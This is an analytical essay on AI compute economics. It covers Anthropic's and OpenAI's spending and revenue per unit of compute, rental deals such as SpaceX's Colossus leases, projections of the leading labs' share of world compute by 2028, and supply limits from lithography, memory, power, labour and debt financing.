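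Anthropic's S-1 is good evidence that it already accepts this trade-off. The company reports that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, yet at least two-thirds of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research, training and internal use. Anthropic could have served more customers by moving chips away from researchers, but it didn't move enough to meet demand. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of its business plan is to have AI systems help build their successors, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

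Patel also infers that a larger share of Anthropic's new compute has more recently gone to research, because by August 2026 the company was adding more compute each month but its revenue gains had levelled off. The dollar figures don't establish such a shift in the third quarter, though Patel may have better evidence in megawatts. Anthropic added $2.2 billion to its quarterly compute bill in the second quarter and $4.3 billion in the third, when revenue grew by a smaller amount. But if the short-term compute cost twice as much as usual, the third-quarter addition was worth only about $1.8 billion at normal prices, and revenue per unit of new compute barely changed.

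22V Research (2026), which advises investors, expects the share of Anthropic's compute that earns money to increase as demand for frontier training stabilises, the opposite of what Patel expects. The disagreement is mainly about whether adding compute to research will keep producing better models. If it does, Anthropic has a reason to keep adding it, but if the gains shrink, selling the compute to customers makes more sense.

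Shareholders may press a lab to use its compute to serve customers rather than to train models. Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of a lab that has 20 gigawatts and moves 10% of it from customers to training. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, the lab would give up $200 billion of annual revenue, which its investors would surely question.

Other shareholders have little control over Anthropic's decisions. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust chooses the majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to weigh its stated mission against shareholders' financial interests. Shareholders could still sell, and a low share price would make it more expensive to raise money again. But Anthropic has over $200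 billion after the offering, so it doesn't have to worry about that for a while.

The supply contracts restrict Anthropic more, because it must pay suppliers their guaranteed minimums whether the chips serve customers or run experiments that fail. If revenue grows more slowly than Anthropic expected, the quickest way to increase it is to give customers a larger share of the compute. The pressure to take compute from research is therefore likely to be greatest when the commercial return on compute is disappointing, which is also when outside capital is hardest to get.

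### How OpenAI compares

OpenAI's filing is still confidential, so the best figures come from its audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion.

OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025 and brought in about 80 cents of revenue per dollar of compute, more than Anthropic's 63 cents. But its other costs were roughly $17.7 billion, more than its entire revenue. By the self-financing formula, OpenAI therefore had nothing left to spend on compute and depended on investors for all of it. Some of those costs, such as pay in shares, probably didn't require cash, which would make the actual shortfall smaller.

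The figures for 2026 are less reliable. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites an unnamed Reuters source who said that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI declined to comment and was trying to raise money at the time. Brockman's figure of $50 billion for compute spending in 2026 is more reliable because he gave it in testimony, but it is for planned spending.

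If both figures are right, OpenAI will earn less than a dollar of revenue per dollar of compute in 2026, since its revenue was below the $50 billion rate for most of the year. Anthropic earned $1.77 per dollar of compute over the first nine months. Patel said in August that people believed OpenAI could become profitable in the third quarter. This is possible only if a large part of OpenAI's $50 billion in compute spending falls in the last months of the year, and it would then need much higher revenue to stay profitable.

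## Why the leading labs can outbid others, and what works against them

A lab's share of the world's compute rises only while it gets a larger share of new compute than it has of existing compute. To do that, it has to outbid other buyers for the next megawatt. A high return on compute helps it do so only if the return is higher than what those buyers earn.

Suppose two labs bid for 50 megawatts, which the owner rents out in blocks of 10. Each lab serves its best-paying customers first, so each additional block earns less. Lab A would earn $50 million a year per megawatt from its first block, then $40 million, $30 million and $20 million. Lab B would earn $28 million, then $22 million, $16 million and $10 million. A takes three blocks and B takes two, at a rent of $20 to $22 million a year per megawatt. Below $20 million, A would want a fourth block, and above $22 million, B would give up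 its second.

| | Lab A gets | Lab B gets | Rent per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 MW | 20 MW | $20–22 million |
| Both labs earn 50% more | 30 MW | 20 MW | $30–33 million |
| Only Lab A earns 50% more | 40 MW | 10 MW | $22–28 million |

When both labs earn more, they split the compute as before and its owner collects a higher rent. Lab A's share grows only when it gets further ahead of Lab B in earnings. For the same reason, OpenAI and Anthropic raise rents when they bid against each other, but their combined share stays the same.

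The example also shows that average revenue per megawatt can overstate what a lab would pay for more compute. Lab A earns $40 million per megawatt on average but wouldn't pay more than $20 million for a fourth block. Dylan Patel's $50 million figure for Anthropic is also an average, and it covers only the capacity that serves users. A lab's bid for research compute depends even less on current revenue, because it reflects what the lab and its investors expect better models to earn later.

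### Spreading the cost of training

A lab pays once to train a model, however many people use it. Dwarkesh Patel points out that the cost of teaching a model a new skill is spread over billions of sessions, which favours the lab with the most users.

This has already happened at Anthropic. In the first half of 2025, it spent at least $1.2 billion on compute for research, training and internal use, slightly more than its entire revenue. A year later it spent about five times as much, but that was only about 36% of its revenue. The share could be higher, but not above 55%, which is what Anthropic spent on all its compute.

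Economies of scale affect which labs can afford to train a model that earns $50 million per megawatt. They don't directly raise what a lab will pay for the next megawatt, because once a model exists, its training cost doesn't change what another megawatt of inference earns. Anthropic has also used its larger revenue to pay for more research, which makes it more expensive for others to keep up.

Companies that serve open-weight models avoid this cost. Dylan Patel says anyone can rent a rack of Nvidia chips, download the Chinese model Kimi and sell access to it through OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models. He says they will make money at the ordinary rent of $10 to $15 million per megawatt. These sellers compete with the labs for customers and also bid for compute, which Patel says has already started to push up the ordinary rent.

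### Charging more when compute is scarce

Dwarkesh Patel argues that even a small lead is worth a lot when compute is scarce. Suppose a job takes $10 of compute on either of two models, and both labs rent that compute at a price fixed by contract. The customer values the better model's work at $15 and the weaker model's at $12. If compute is plentiful, competition pushes the weaker model's price down to about $10. The customer then gains $2 by using it, and won't pay more than $13 for the better one. If compute is scarce, the weaker model can sell for $12 and the better one for $15. Scarcity therefore raises the leader's markup from $3 to $5.

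Anthropic's high revenue per megawatt in the spring of 2026 fits this account, since customers wanted more than it could supply. But Anthropic dealt with much of the shortage by rationing. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, writes that Anthropic counted use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against subscribers' limits. When Anthropic introduced such caps, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. The leader can charge a scarcity markup only while its rivals are also short of compute.

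A leading lab also has to stay in the lead. The blogger tmychow found in *The Intelligence Consolidation* that models stayed among the five most used on OpenRouter for a mean of just over six weeks and a median of three. Developers who use such a service can switch models easily and care a lot about performance. The figures date from early 2025 and count models rather than companies, so a lab that replaces its own model with a better one adds to the turnover without losing any customers.

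Other customers switch less. tmychow compares chatbots to web search, where people pick one service and stay with it. Marciniak (2026) notes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that companies also find it expensive to leave a supplier once they have built their data, security procedures and staff training around it.

A lab books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to decide how much to bid without knowing whether it will have the best model by then. If several labs have a similar chance of leading, their bids should be similar. But if the lead only passes between OpenAI and Anthropic, their combined share of AI spending can still grow.

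A lab also earns a smaller scarcity markup if it doesn't sell its best model. Dylan Patel thinks that when labs hold models back for safety reasons, their revenue per megawatt may stall or even fall, because rivals' models become competitive again.

### Learning from customers and building successors

The other two advantages are more speculative. If models learn from the work they do for customers, the most widely used model will gain the most experience. Dwarkesh Patel raises this possibility and expects such learning to matter eventually. Labs already use customer data to some extent, but nothing in their accounts shows that it has raised what the leaders earn from compute. Wide use also helps trailing labs, which can train on the leader's output, as Anthropic accuses MiniMax of doing.

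The last advantage is that a lab with a better model can use it to build the next one. Dylan Patel thinks this will make compute worth more inside the labs than outside. A trading firm that earns $200 million a year from a megawatt of compute might pay Anthropic $100 million for it, but Anthropic would refuse if it could earn more by using the megawatt for research. His evidence is that OpenAI gives its own staff a very fast version of its model, which it also sells.

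The labs use their models in research, but it is much less certain that this widens their lead over other labs, since those labs can buy access to the same models. A lab has an exclusive advantage only to the extent that its internal models are better than the ones it sells. Its customers can also be its rivals. Dylan Patel repeats a rumour that Meta once accounted for as much as 10% of Anthropic's business, and he says Meta made far more by improving its advertising with Claude than Anthropic made from Meta. Meta can then use that money to bid for compute.

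### The test at SpaceX

SpaceX provides the best evidence of what the labs will pay for compute. It owns large data centres and has its own lab, which makes the Grok models, so it can either use its chips or rent them to competitors. In May 2026 it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. SpaceX's prospectus, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, put the price at $1.25 billion a month, after a lower initial rate, for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus II. That is $15 billion a year, or $50 million for each of Colossus 1's 300 megawatts, but the per-megawatt figure is too high because the payment also covers capacity at Colossus II.

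The two companies have since enlarged the deal. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which it expects in December. At Dylan Patel's figure of $25 to $40 million per megawatt a year, that would rent 0.9 to 1.5 gigawatts. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* reports that SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts in total at the end of September, so Anthropic would be renting the equivalent of more than half of that.

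Google's $920 million a month gives a second price. Alderson guesses that its 110,000 chips are Nvidia GB200s. At 2.1 kilowatts each, these would draw about 230 megawatts, and the rent would be about $48 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. Counting the power for cooling would lower the rent per megawatt, bringing it closer to Patel's upper figure of $40 million.

*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these rentals bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, has sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. The obvious interpretation is that SpaceX earns more from renting compute to Anthropic than it could from Grok.

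But Colossus 1 may have been worth unusually little to SpaceX. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites Bloomberg reporting that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* also says the site's mix of chips made it a poor fit for training Grok, though Anthropic could use it for inference. These problems explain the first rental better than the later ones. Colossus II was supposed to have only Blackwell chips and to train SpaceX's best models, yet SpaceX has rented out part of it too.

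Alderson gives other reasons for caution. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and large rental contracts made it look more valuable. Google was a major SpaceX shareholder and would benefit from a higher valuation. Musk was also in a legal fight with OpenAI, so he had a reason to help its main competitor. Alderson still thinks the shortage of compute was real. The enlarged deal supports his view, because Anthropic agreed to pay more after the share sale.

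These deals are only weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic in particular can outbid everyone else, because several kinds of buyer will pay high rents for compute that is ready to use. Google paid at least as much per megawatt as Anthropic did, by Patel's figures. Reflection AI, a much smaller lab, is also a tenant, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026).

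SpaceX and Anthropic have the same right to end their contracts early. Musk has said that SpaceX asked for the short term, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic generally can't cancel its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. According to an unconfirmed account of a meeting with analysts, Anthropic would end the SpaceX arrangement by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would willingly take the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite. The $25 to $40 million is therefore the price of getting compute immediately and for a short time, and we can't infer from it what the labs would pay for most of the world's compute.

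### Who keeps the surplus

Dwarkesh Patel finds it strange that Anthropic can rent compute for $10 to $15 million per megawatt and turn it into $50 million, since owners should be able to charge more if buyers compete. Dylan Patel explains that most owners need a customer before they can build. A cloud company finds a lab willing to sign a long contract, takes that commitment to lenders, and only then gets the money for chips. This puts the lab in a strong bargaining position, so he expects most compute to rent for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027.

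SpaceX and Meta can build data centers with their own money before finding a tenant. At a construction cost of $50 million per megawatt, annual rent of $25 to $40 million per megawatt covers construction in 15 to 24 months, before running expenses. Alderson estimates that electricity, one of those expenses, costs about 1% of what Anthropic pays. The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump* reports that SpaceX's AI business made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter, after a loss of $1.7 billion a year earlier. Those results also include Grok and the coding tool Cursor.

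A lab that can wait can avoid such rents by arranging its own capacity. Dylan Patel says Anthropic would even borrow at 20% interest rather than pay SpaceX $50 million per megawatt. If chips and buildings cost $50 million per megawatt and last five years, depreciation and interest each come to $10 million per megawatt in the first year. The $20 million total is well below SpaceX's price, even with power and staff added. Anthropic has begun to lease chips and place them in data centres that partners run for it. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the company says it will use this capacity to replace expensive short-term compute.

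This doesn't protect a lab from companies further up the supply chain. Once Nvidia sees what SpaceX charges, it can raise its own prices, and memory makers can then do the same. Dylan Patel says memory companies and the makers of chip substrates (the boards on which chips are mounted) have raised prices quickly, while TSMC, which manufactures most advanced chips, has raised them slowly. The division of profits has changed more than once. A year earlier, hardware companies were making large margins while the labs sold their models at a loss.

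Higher compute prices limit how fast the labs can grow using only their own revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $18 to $27 million per megawatt across all its compute. Costs other than compute took almost half of that, leaving $9 to $14 million to spend on each megawatt. Anthropic could pay SpaceX's prices for some of its compute, but not all.

Dylan Patel thinks the two labs would have to pay $25 to $50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the world's compute in 2028. He also thinks revenue could reach $70 to $80 million per megawatt across a whole lab by the end of 2027. If other costs still took half, the lab would have $35 to $40 million per megawatt left for compute. That would cover most of the price range he gives, but only if revenue per megawatt roughly triples or quadruples first.

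The labs' share doesn't necessarily fall when suppliers take more of the surplus, though. A company that serves Kimi and earns slightly more than $15 million per megawatt has to give up its chips when rent reaches $25 million per megawatt, while Anthropic can keep its most profitable chips. Expensive compute could therefore slow the labs' growth but still increase their share of the total, because it hurts their weaker competitors more.

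### Owners with labs of their own

The five hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI compute, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't use most of it unless these companies rent out much of their share. Several have been willing to so far. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* lists Anthropic's agreements for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and another 5 from Google and Broadcom. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also investors in Anthropic, so they share in its gains even when it competes with their own models.

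A compute owner with its own lab has reasons to refuse a bid that exceeds what it could earn by using the compute itself. Suppose Meta can make $20 million a year from a megawatt and believes that renting it to Anthropic would cost it $10 million in lost business. It should refuse anything below $30 million. Dylan Patel says Meta is hoarding compute and can decide later whether to use it or rent it out. He doubts that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell enough for the two labs to take 70 to 80% of new capacity.

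Google's rental from SpaceX strengthens this doubt. Google owns more AI compute than anyone else and was still paying a very high price for more. It may have needed the chips for its cloud customers, for Gemini or for both. Either way, Google had uses for compute that were worth more than the ordinary rent, and Anthropic has to compete with those uses when it bids for Google's own chips.

### Whether new entrants are shut out

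Economists call an industry a natural monopoly when a single firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than several firms could. This tends to happen when fixed costs are high and each additional customer costs little to serve. Anthropic's costs have some of this structure. In the first half of 2026, it spent more than twice as much on compute for research, training and internal use as on compute for paying customers.

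Marciniak's review of research on AI and large technology companies describes a cumulative advantage, in which compute brings in revenue that pays for more compute. The review has no economic model of this loop, so it can't be used to estimate how strong the advantage is. Marciniak also warns that a market can look varied but be concentrated further up the supply chain, when competing models depend on the same clouds or chips. By this reasoning, Google, Amazon and Nvidia hold some of the power in this market even if Anthropic uses the compute.

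tmychow argues from the history of chipmaking that rising costs will leave only a few labs. In the early 2000s, 26 companies could make chips with the 130-nanometre process. In 2020 only three could make them with the much more expensive 7-nanometre process. The essay contrasts this with trading firms, many of which survive because each has its own secrets and there is only so much money to be made from any one of them. AI labs, it argues, get better mainly by using more compute, and their secrets leak because California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

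The comparison with chips is also weaker because AI secrets leak. A chipmaker can't learn TSMC's process by buying its products, but an AI developer can learn a lot from published research and a competitor's output. According to the essay, the industry will consolidate only if scaling keeps working. If capabilities stop improving, open models would turn AI into a cheap commodity. If progress slows and depends more on new research ideas, there would be several labs with different specialities.

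Some also argue that entrants are already shut out because building data centers takes too long. A newcomer with a better training method would need around $50 billion of capital for each gigawatt and would have to wait a year or two for construction. By then the established labs could copy the method and use it with more compute. After OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, for example, other developers had their own versions within months.

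One of those developers, DeepSeek, had far less compute than OpenAI, so the same example also shows that a small lab can catch up. Newcomers can also rent compute. Renting enough to pre-train Mythos (under 200 megawatts for about two months) would cost up to $0.5 billion at ordinary prices and up to $1.3 billion at SpaceX's. Experiments would add a lot to this cost unless the newcomer copied the leaders' methods.

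Forecasts that AI training would become too expensive for even the largest companies also now look too pessimistic. tmychow estimated that the largest training run of 2028 would require a data centre costing $152 to $304 billion, and thought even Microsoft would struggle to pay for it. Amazon now plans to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone.

Money and compute alone don't make a newcomer a strong bidder, though. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, according to Alderson, and soon had one of the largest collections of AI chips in the world. But Grok never attracted as many customers as its rivals did, and SpaceX now makes most of its AI revenue by renting out computing capacity.

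## How far the labs' share can rise and what limits the build-out

If OpenAI and Anthropic keep outbidding others, how quickly their share rises depends on two growth rates. Let s be their share today, a the factor by which their compute grows each year, and w the factor by which the world's compute grows. After t years, their share is:

s × (a/w)^t

In the example from Epoch AI, the labs' share starts at 20% and their total grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, so the formula gives a share of 84% after five years.

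The formula stops working well before the labs' share reaches 100%, because they can't take more new compute than is added. To keep following the formula in a year they start with share s, they need s × (a − 1)/(w − 1) of the compute added that year, which in the example is 1.5 times their share. That is 30% of additions in the first year, 95% in the fifth and 126% in the sixth. They can then grow hardly any faster than the world does, unless they take over chips that other companies already use, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

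Small differences in the growth rates change the result a lot. The table starts from the two labs' 18% share of running compute at the end of 2025. For the labs, 4 is OpenAI's recent growth rate and 3.4 is roughly what its plans for 2027 imply. For the world, 3 is the growth rate in 2025 and 2.6 is Epoch AI's latest estimate.

| Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Share at the end of 2028 | Share passes 50% |
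|---|---|---|---|
| ×4 | ×2.6 | 66% | spring 2028 |
| ×4 | ×3 | 43% | mid-2029 |
| ×3.4 | ×2.6 | 40% | autumn 2029 |
| ×3.4 | ×3 | 26% | early 2034 |

The two labs have most of the world's compute by the end of 2028 only in the first row, and to get there they must take about 80% of the compute added that year. The third row uses the more recent figure for both the labs and the world, but Anthropic has been growing faster than OpenAI, which could raise the combined rate above 3.4.

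### The 2028 claim on its own numbers

Dylan Patel gave enough figures in the August interview to test his claim. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028, bringing the total to over 200. The two labs begin with almost 4 gigawatts. If they take 30% of additions in 2026, 45% in 2027 and 75% in 2028, they end 2028 with 4 + 9 + 22.5 + 52.5 = 88 gigawatts, or 44% of 200.

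That isn't most of the world's power capacity, but his claim is about "usable flops", and the labs would hold more of the newest chips. Suppose a gigawatt added in 2026 does twice as much work as a gigawatt of the older stock, one added in 2027 three times as much and one added in 2028 4.5 times as much. The world total is then equivalent to 575 gigawatts of the older stock, of which the labs hold 326, or 57%. These weights are an assumption, though they are roughly in line with his figure of three to five times for new chips.

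The 75% is the weakest of these inputs. It is the midpoint of the 70 to 80% of additions that Patel says the labs would have to take in 2028 to reach 100 gigawatts, a goal he calls very aggressive. If that share kept rising by 15 points a year, it would be 60% in 2028.

| Labs' share of 2028 additions | Share of power | Share of computing power | Share of computing power, smaller starting stock |
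|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| 60% | 39% | 48% | 51% |
| 75% | 44% | 57% | 59% |

On the trend he describes, the labs would therefore have about half of the world's computing power at the end of 2028. To be sure of a majority, they would need around 63% of the computing power added that year. They would need 54% if the world's stock tripled every year, but in his figures the labs start with a smaller share and the stock grows more slowly in 2028.

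The last column of the table corrects the starting point. If the world has 200 gigawatts after adding 150, it had 50 at the beginning of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need only about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other overheads. Patel doesn't count those overheads. He explained earlier in 2026, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that his gigawatts measure the power the servers draw and that the supply has to be 20 to 30% larger. On his definition, Epoch AI's 30 gigawatts are about 23 to 25, about half of the 50 that his total implies.

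One possible explanation is that the 200 gigawatts include ordinary servers. Gartner forecasts that ordinary servers will use about 195 terawatt-hours in 2026, an average of 22 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware. The smaller starting stock of 25 gigawatts also fits the labs' known share better, since their 4 gigawatts is 16% of 25 but only 8% of 50. But using the smaller stock adds only two or three percentage points to their share in 2028, because most of the compute will be new by then.

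Other changes to the inputs matter just as little. Patel says both labs will be "above 5" gigawatts at the end of 2026, which implies they take closer to 20% than 30% of that year's additions. Using 20% lowers the 57% figure by about one point. If chips improve more slowly, with weights of 1.5, 2 and 2.7, the labs still get 53%. The 100-gigawatt version is much harder to reach, since the labs would need 92% of the additions in 2028 even after taking 30% in 2026 and 45% in 2027.

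The total build-out may also be smaller than he expects. He told Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked why the world would add only 80 gigawatts in 2028, that 80 was his upper bound. At $50 billion per gigawatt, 150 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion over three years. His figures for capital expenditure in those years total between $5 trillion and $7 trillion, depending on which of his two estimates for 2028 we use, and some of that money pays for later capacity.

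Gartner's forecast is far lower still. Gartner expects AI servers to use 258 terawatt-hours in 2027, an average of 29 gigawatts, while Patel's additions imply that total capacity grows from at least 55 gigawatts to at least 105 during that year. Servers don't always draw their full power, but for both to be right, they would have to draw well under half of it on average. Gartner's forecast is probably too low, because the chips sold by the end of 2025 could already draw almost 29 gigawatts.

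The labs' share can rise even if the total build-out is smaller than expected. If they had firm contracts for 22.5 gigawatts in 2027 and the world added only 40 gigawatts instead of 50, they would get 56% of additions instead of 45%. Their share would fall only if delays affected their own sites more than others'.

The largest labs cannot buy China's compute at any price. Patel expects China to have at most 30 of the world's 200 gigawatts in 2028, or 15%. He thinks it could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, mostly with domestic chips, and that this would provide about as much compute as 20 gigawatts of American chips. The Chinese build-out therefore has little effect on the claim about 2028, but it makes shares like the 84% in Epoch AI's example hard to believe.

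### Chips and memory

Patel thinks that by 2028 or 2029 the main limit on AI compute will be lithography, the step in chipmaking that prints patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes machines that print with it on a commercial scale.

His calculation starts from the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The main chips take about 55,000 wafers, and each wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can do roughly 590,000 passes a year. Making a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines.

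Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines when Patel made this estimate, and he expected ASML to deliver 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027. The table compares these numbers with the gigawatts he expected the world to add, treating all the new chips as Rubins.

| Year | World additions | EUV machines needed | Machines at the start of the year | Part needed for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 105 | 250–300 | 35–42% |
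| 2027 | 50 GW | 175 | 320–370 | 47–55% |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 245 | 400–450 | 54–61% |

There could be enough machines for 70 gigawatts in 2028, but AI would need more than half of them, leaving less than half for phones and computers. Patel expects around 700 machines by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if all were used for AI. The limit could be somewhat higher because newer machines are faster, which he leaves out for simplicity.

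Dwarkesh Patel doubts that such a small part of the supply chain could hold up the rest for long. The three and a half ASML machines needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs $50 billion, so someone should be willing to pay ASML and its suppliers to expand. Dylan Patel agrees that they will expand, but expects it to happen slowly. Each machine needs about 18 nearly perfect mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss, where he thinks fewer than a thousand people do this work. Suppliers this far from the labs are also the last to hear how much demand has grown.

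By August, Patel said, Zeiss had accepted that it would have to supply mirrors for 100 machines a year by 2030. In October, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. If those increases apply to EUV machines, and ASML starts from 70 a year, it could make 91 in 2027 and 118 in 2028, passing 100 two years earlier than Patel expected.

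ASML still expects to fall short of demand in both years, and some customers want to place orders for 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter, a rate of 68 a year, so it hasn't begun to deliver the increase. Machines take months to install, so most of those ASML adds in 2028 will come too late to make chips that year.

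Until then, memory is the tighter limit. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, which take about two years to build. Patel expects no significant new factory space before late 2027 or 2028, so for now there would be nowhere to put more machines even if ASML had them.

In the meantime, AI companies can get more memory mainly by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. AI chips use stacked, high-bandwidth memory, and each gigabyte of it takes the wafer area of three to four gigabytes of the ordinary memory used in phones. Patel thinks yearly smartphone sales could fall from 1.1 billion to 500 or 600 million by 2027 as a result. Memory already made up about 30% of the big technology companies' capital expenditure in 2026.

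### Power and permission to build

Patel is much less worried about electricity. The three companies that make the most efficient gas turbines have long waiting lists, but he counts 16 suppliers of gas-powered generators in all. Developers can also use ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. These cost more, but power is such a small part of the cost of compute that the extra expense hardly matters. He estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own and run, and that doubling the price of power would raise this to $1.50.

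The American grid could also supply more than it does. Operators size it for the hottest days of summer, so about a fifth of its capacity is idle most of the time. Patel thinks data centres could use that fifth, about 200 gigawatts, if they had enough batteries or backup generators to get through the peaks, although he admits the regulation is difficult.

Dylan Patel calls labour a huge constraint. Dwarkesh Patel recalls that about 5,000 people worked on a 1.2-gigawatt site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. If the United States built 70% of the 70 gigawatts in 2028, sites like this would need about 200,000 workers at once. The country has roughly 800,000 electricians, who have other work to do. Dylan Patel expects developers to get around the shortage by ordering larger prefabricated sections from Asian factories.

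His argument shows that there is enough equipment to generate the power, but not that a given site will get it on time. In April 2026, Abilene was the only site running in OpenAI's Stargate programme, with 0.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projects more than 9 gigawatts for the whole American programme by 2029. That is only about a fifth of the 44 gigawatts OpenAI would need to have half of the 88 in the test above, so it would have to find the rest elsewhere.

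Local opposition has become a larger problem than he expected. Early in 2026 he thought developers could avoid most red tape by building in remote parts of Texas, Wyoming or New Mexico. By August he listed a ban on data centres in New York, moratoriums in Texas and an attempt in Ohio to make developers pay their neighbours' property taxes. He gave each only a sentence, and they surely differ in scope. Still, about 70% of new AI capacity, measured in watts, is in the United States, and developers who must start again in another state or country lose time even if they eventually get power.

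### What fourfold growth would cost

While the labs' share is small, their compute can grow faster than the world's because they can take compute that would otherwise go to someone else. Once that is no longer possible, they can quadruple their compute every year only if the world's additions quadruple too. Epoch AI calculates that capital expenditure would then have to more than double each year, even though chips keep getting cheaper.

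With performance per dollar improving by 45% a year, spending would have to grow about 2.8-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.45). Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would become $2.8 trillion in 2028, $7.6 trillion in 2029 and $21 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of today's world output. Even the two Patels, discussing how far the build-out might go by the end of 2030, reach only about $10 trillion a year.

Actual forecasts are far below this path. Goldman Sachs (2026) projected in the spring that AI capital expenditure would grow from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, with annual growth falling from 32% to 4%. The bank based this projection on Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales, and the projection soon looked too low. By November, according to Mint's *AI debt is hitting record levels at the worst possible time*, spending forecasts for the four largest hyperscalers, Oracle and the smaller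 cloud companies totaled about $1.6 trillion for 2027, four years earlier than Goldman had projected. That total includes some spending unrelated to AI.

SemiAnalysis expects $11 trillion of spending from 2024 to 2029. Allowing $1 trillion for the first two years leaves $10 trillion for 2026 to 2029, more than twice Goldman's $4.4 trillion for the same years. But even SemiAnalysis' figures imply that spending roughly doubles only once, from 2026 to 2027, and grows more slowly after that.

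Fourfold growth therefore can't last long after the labs run out of compute to take from others. AI progress would still continue, as Epoch AI points out, because companies keep their old chips and the same money buys better new ones. Suppose the world adds 33 million H100e in 2026, ending the year with 53 million, and spending then stays flat. If each dollar buys 45% more compute every year, the stock still grows by a factor of 1.9 in 2027 and 1.7 in 2028.

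### Borrowing the money

Dylan Patel expects the labs to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, while capital expenditure will be about $2 trillion. The labs' revenue can't pay for that, and the hyperscalers now spend nearly all the cash they generate. In SemiAnalysis' model, companies pay $6 trillion of the $11 trillion from their own cash and borrow the other $5 trillion.

The venture capitalist Tunguz calculates that $4 trillion of new AI debt would expand the American corporate bond market by 34%, so $5 trillion would expand it by about 42%. AI companies issued a little over $500 billion of debt in the first eleven months of 2026. If they borrowed less than $1 trillion in 2024, 2025 and 2026 combined, they would have to borrow more than $1.3 trillion a year for the next three years to reach $5 trillion.

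Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines whether lenders would finance this, using Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025, when its revenue was under $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American infrastructure. By August 2026, other companies had arranged almost all of that money as debt, much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged in the spring.

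The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines, leases them to Anthropic for five years and puts the lease payments towards the debt. Lenders can claim the machines if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, has also promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that $30 billion carries 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion lacks Broadcom's protection, is repaid last and carries 8.5% interest.

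Five projects with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts borrowed $15.2 billion for the buildings. A company called Fluidstack rents the space for Anthropic's use, and Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack can't pay the rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the labs' compute. Its best evidence is probably the $4.5 billion from lenders who took the risk on Anthropic and its machines without Broadcom's help. But they supplied only 13% of the money for the chips. For the other 87%, the study shows that lenders trust Broadcom and Google.

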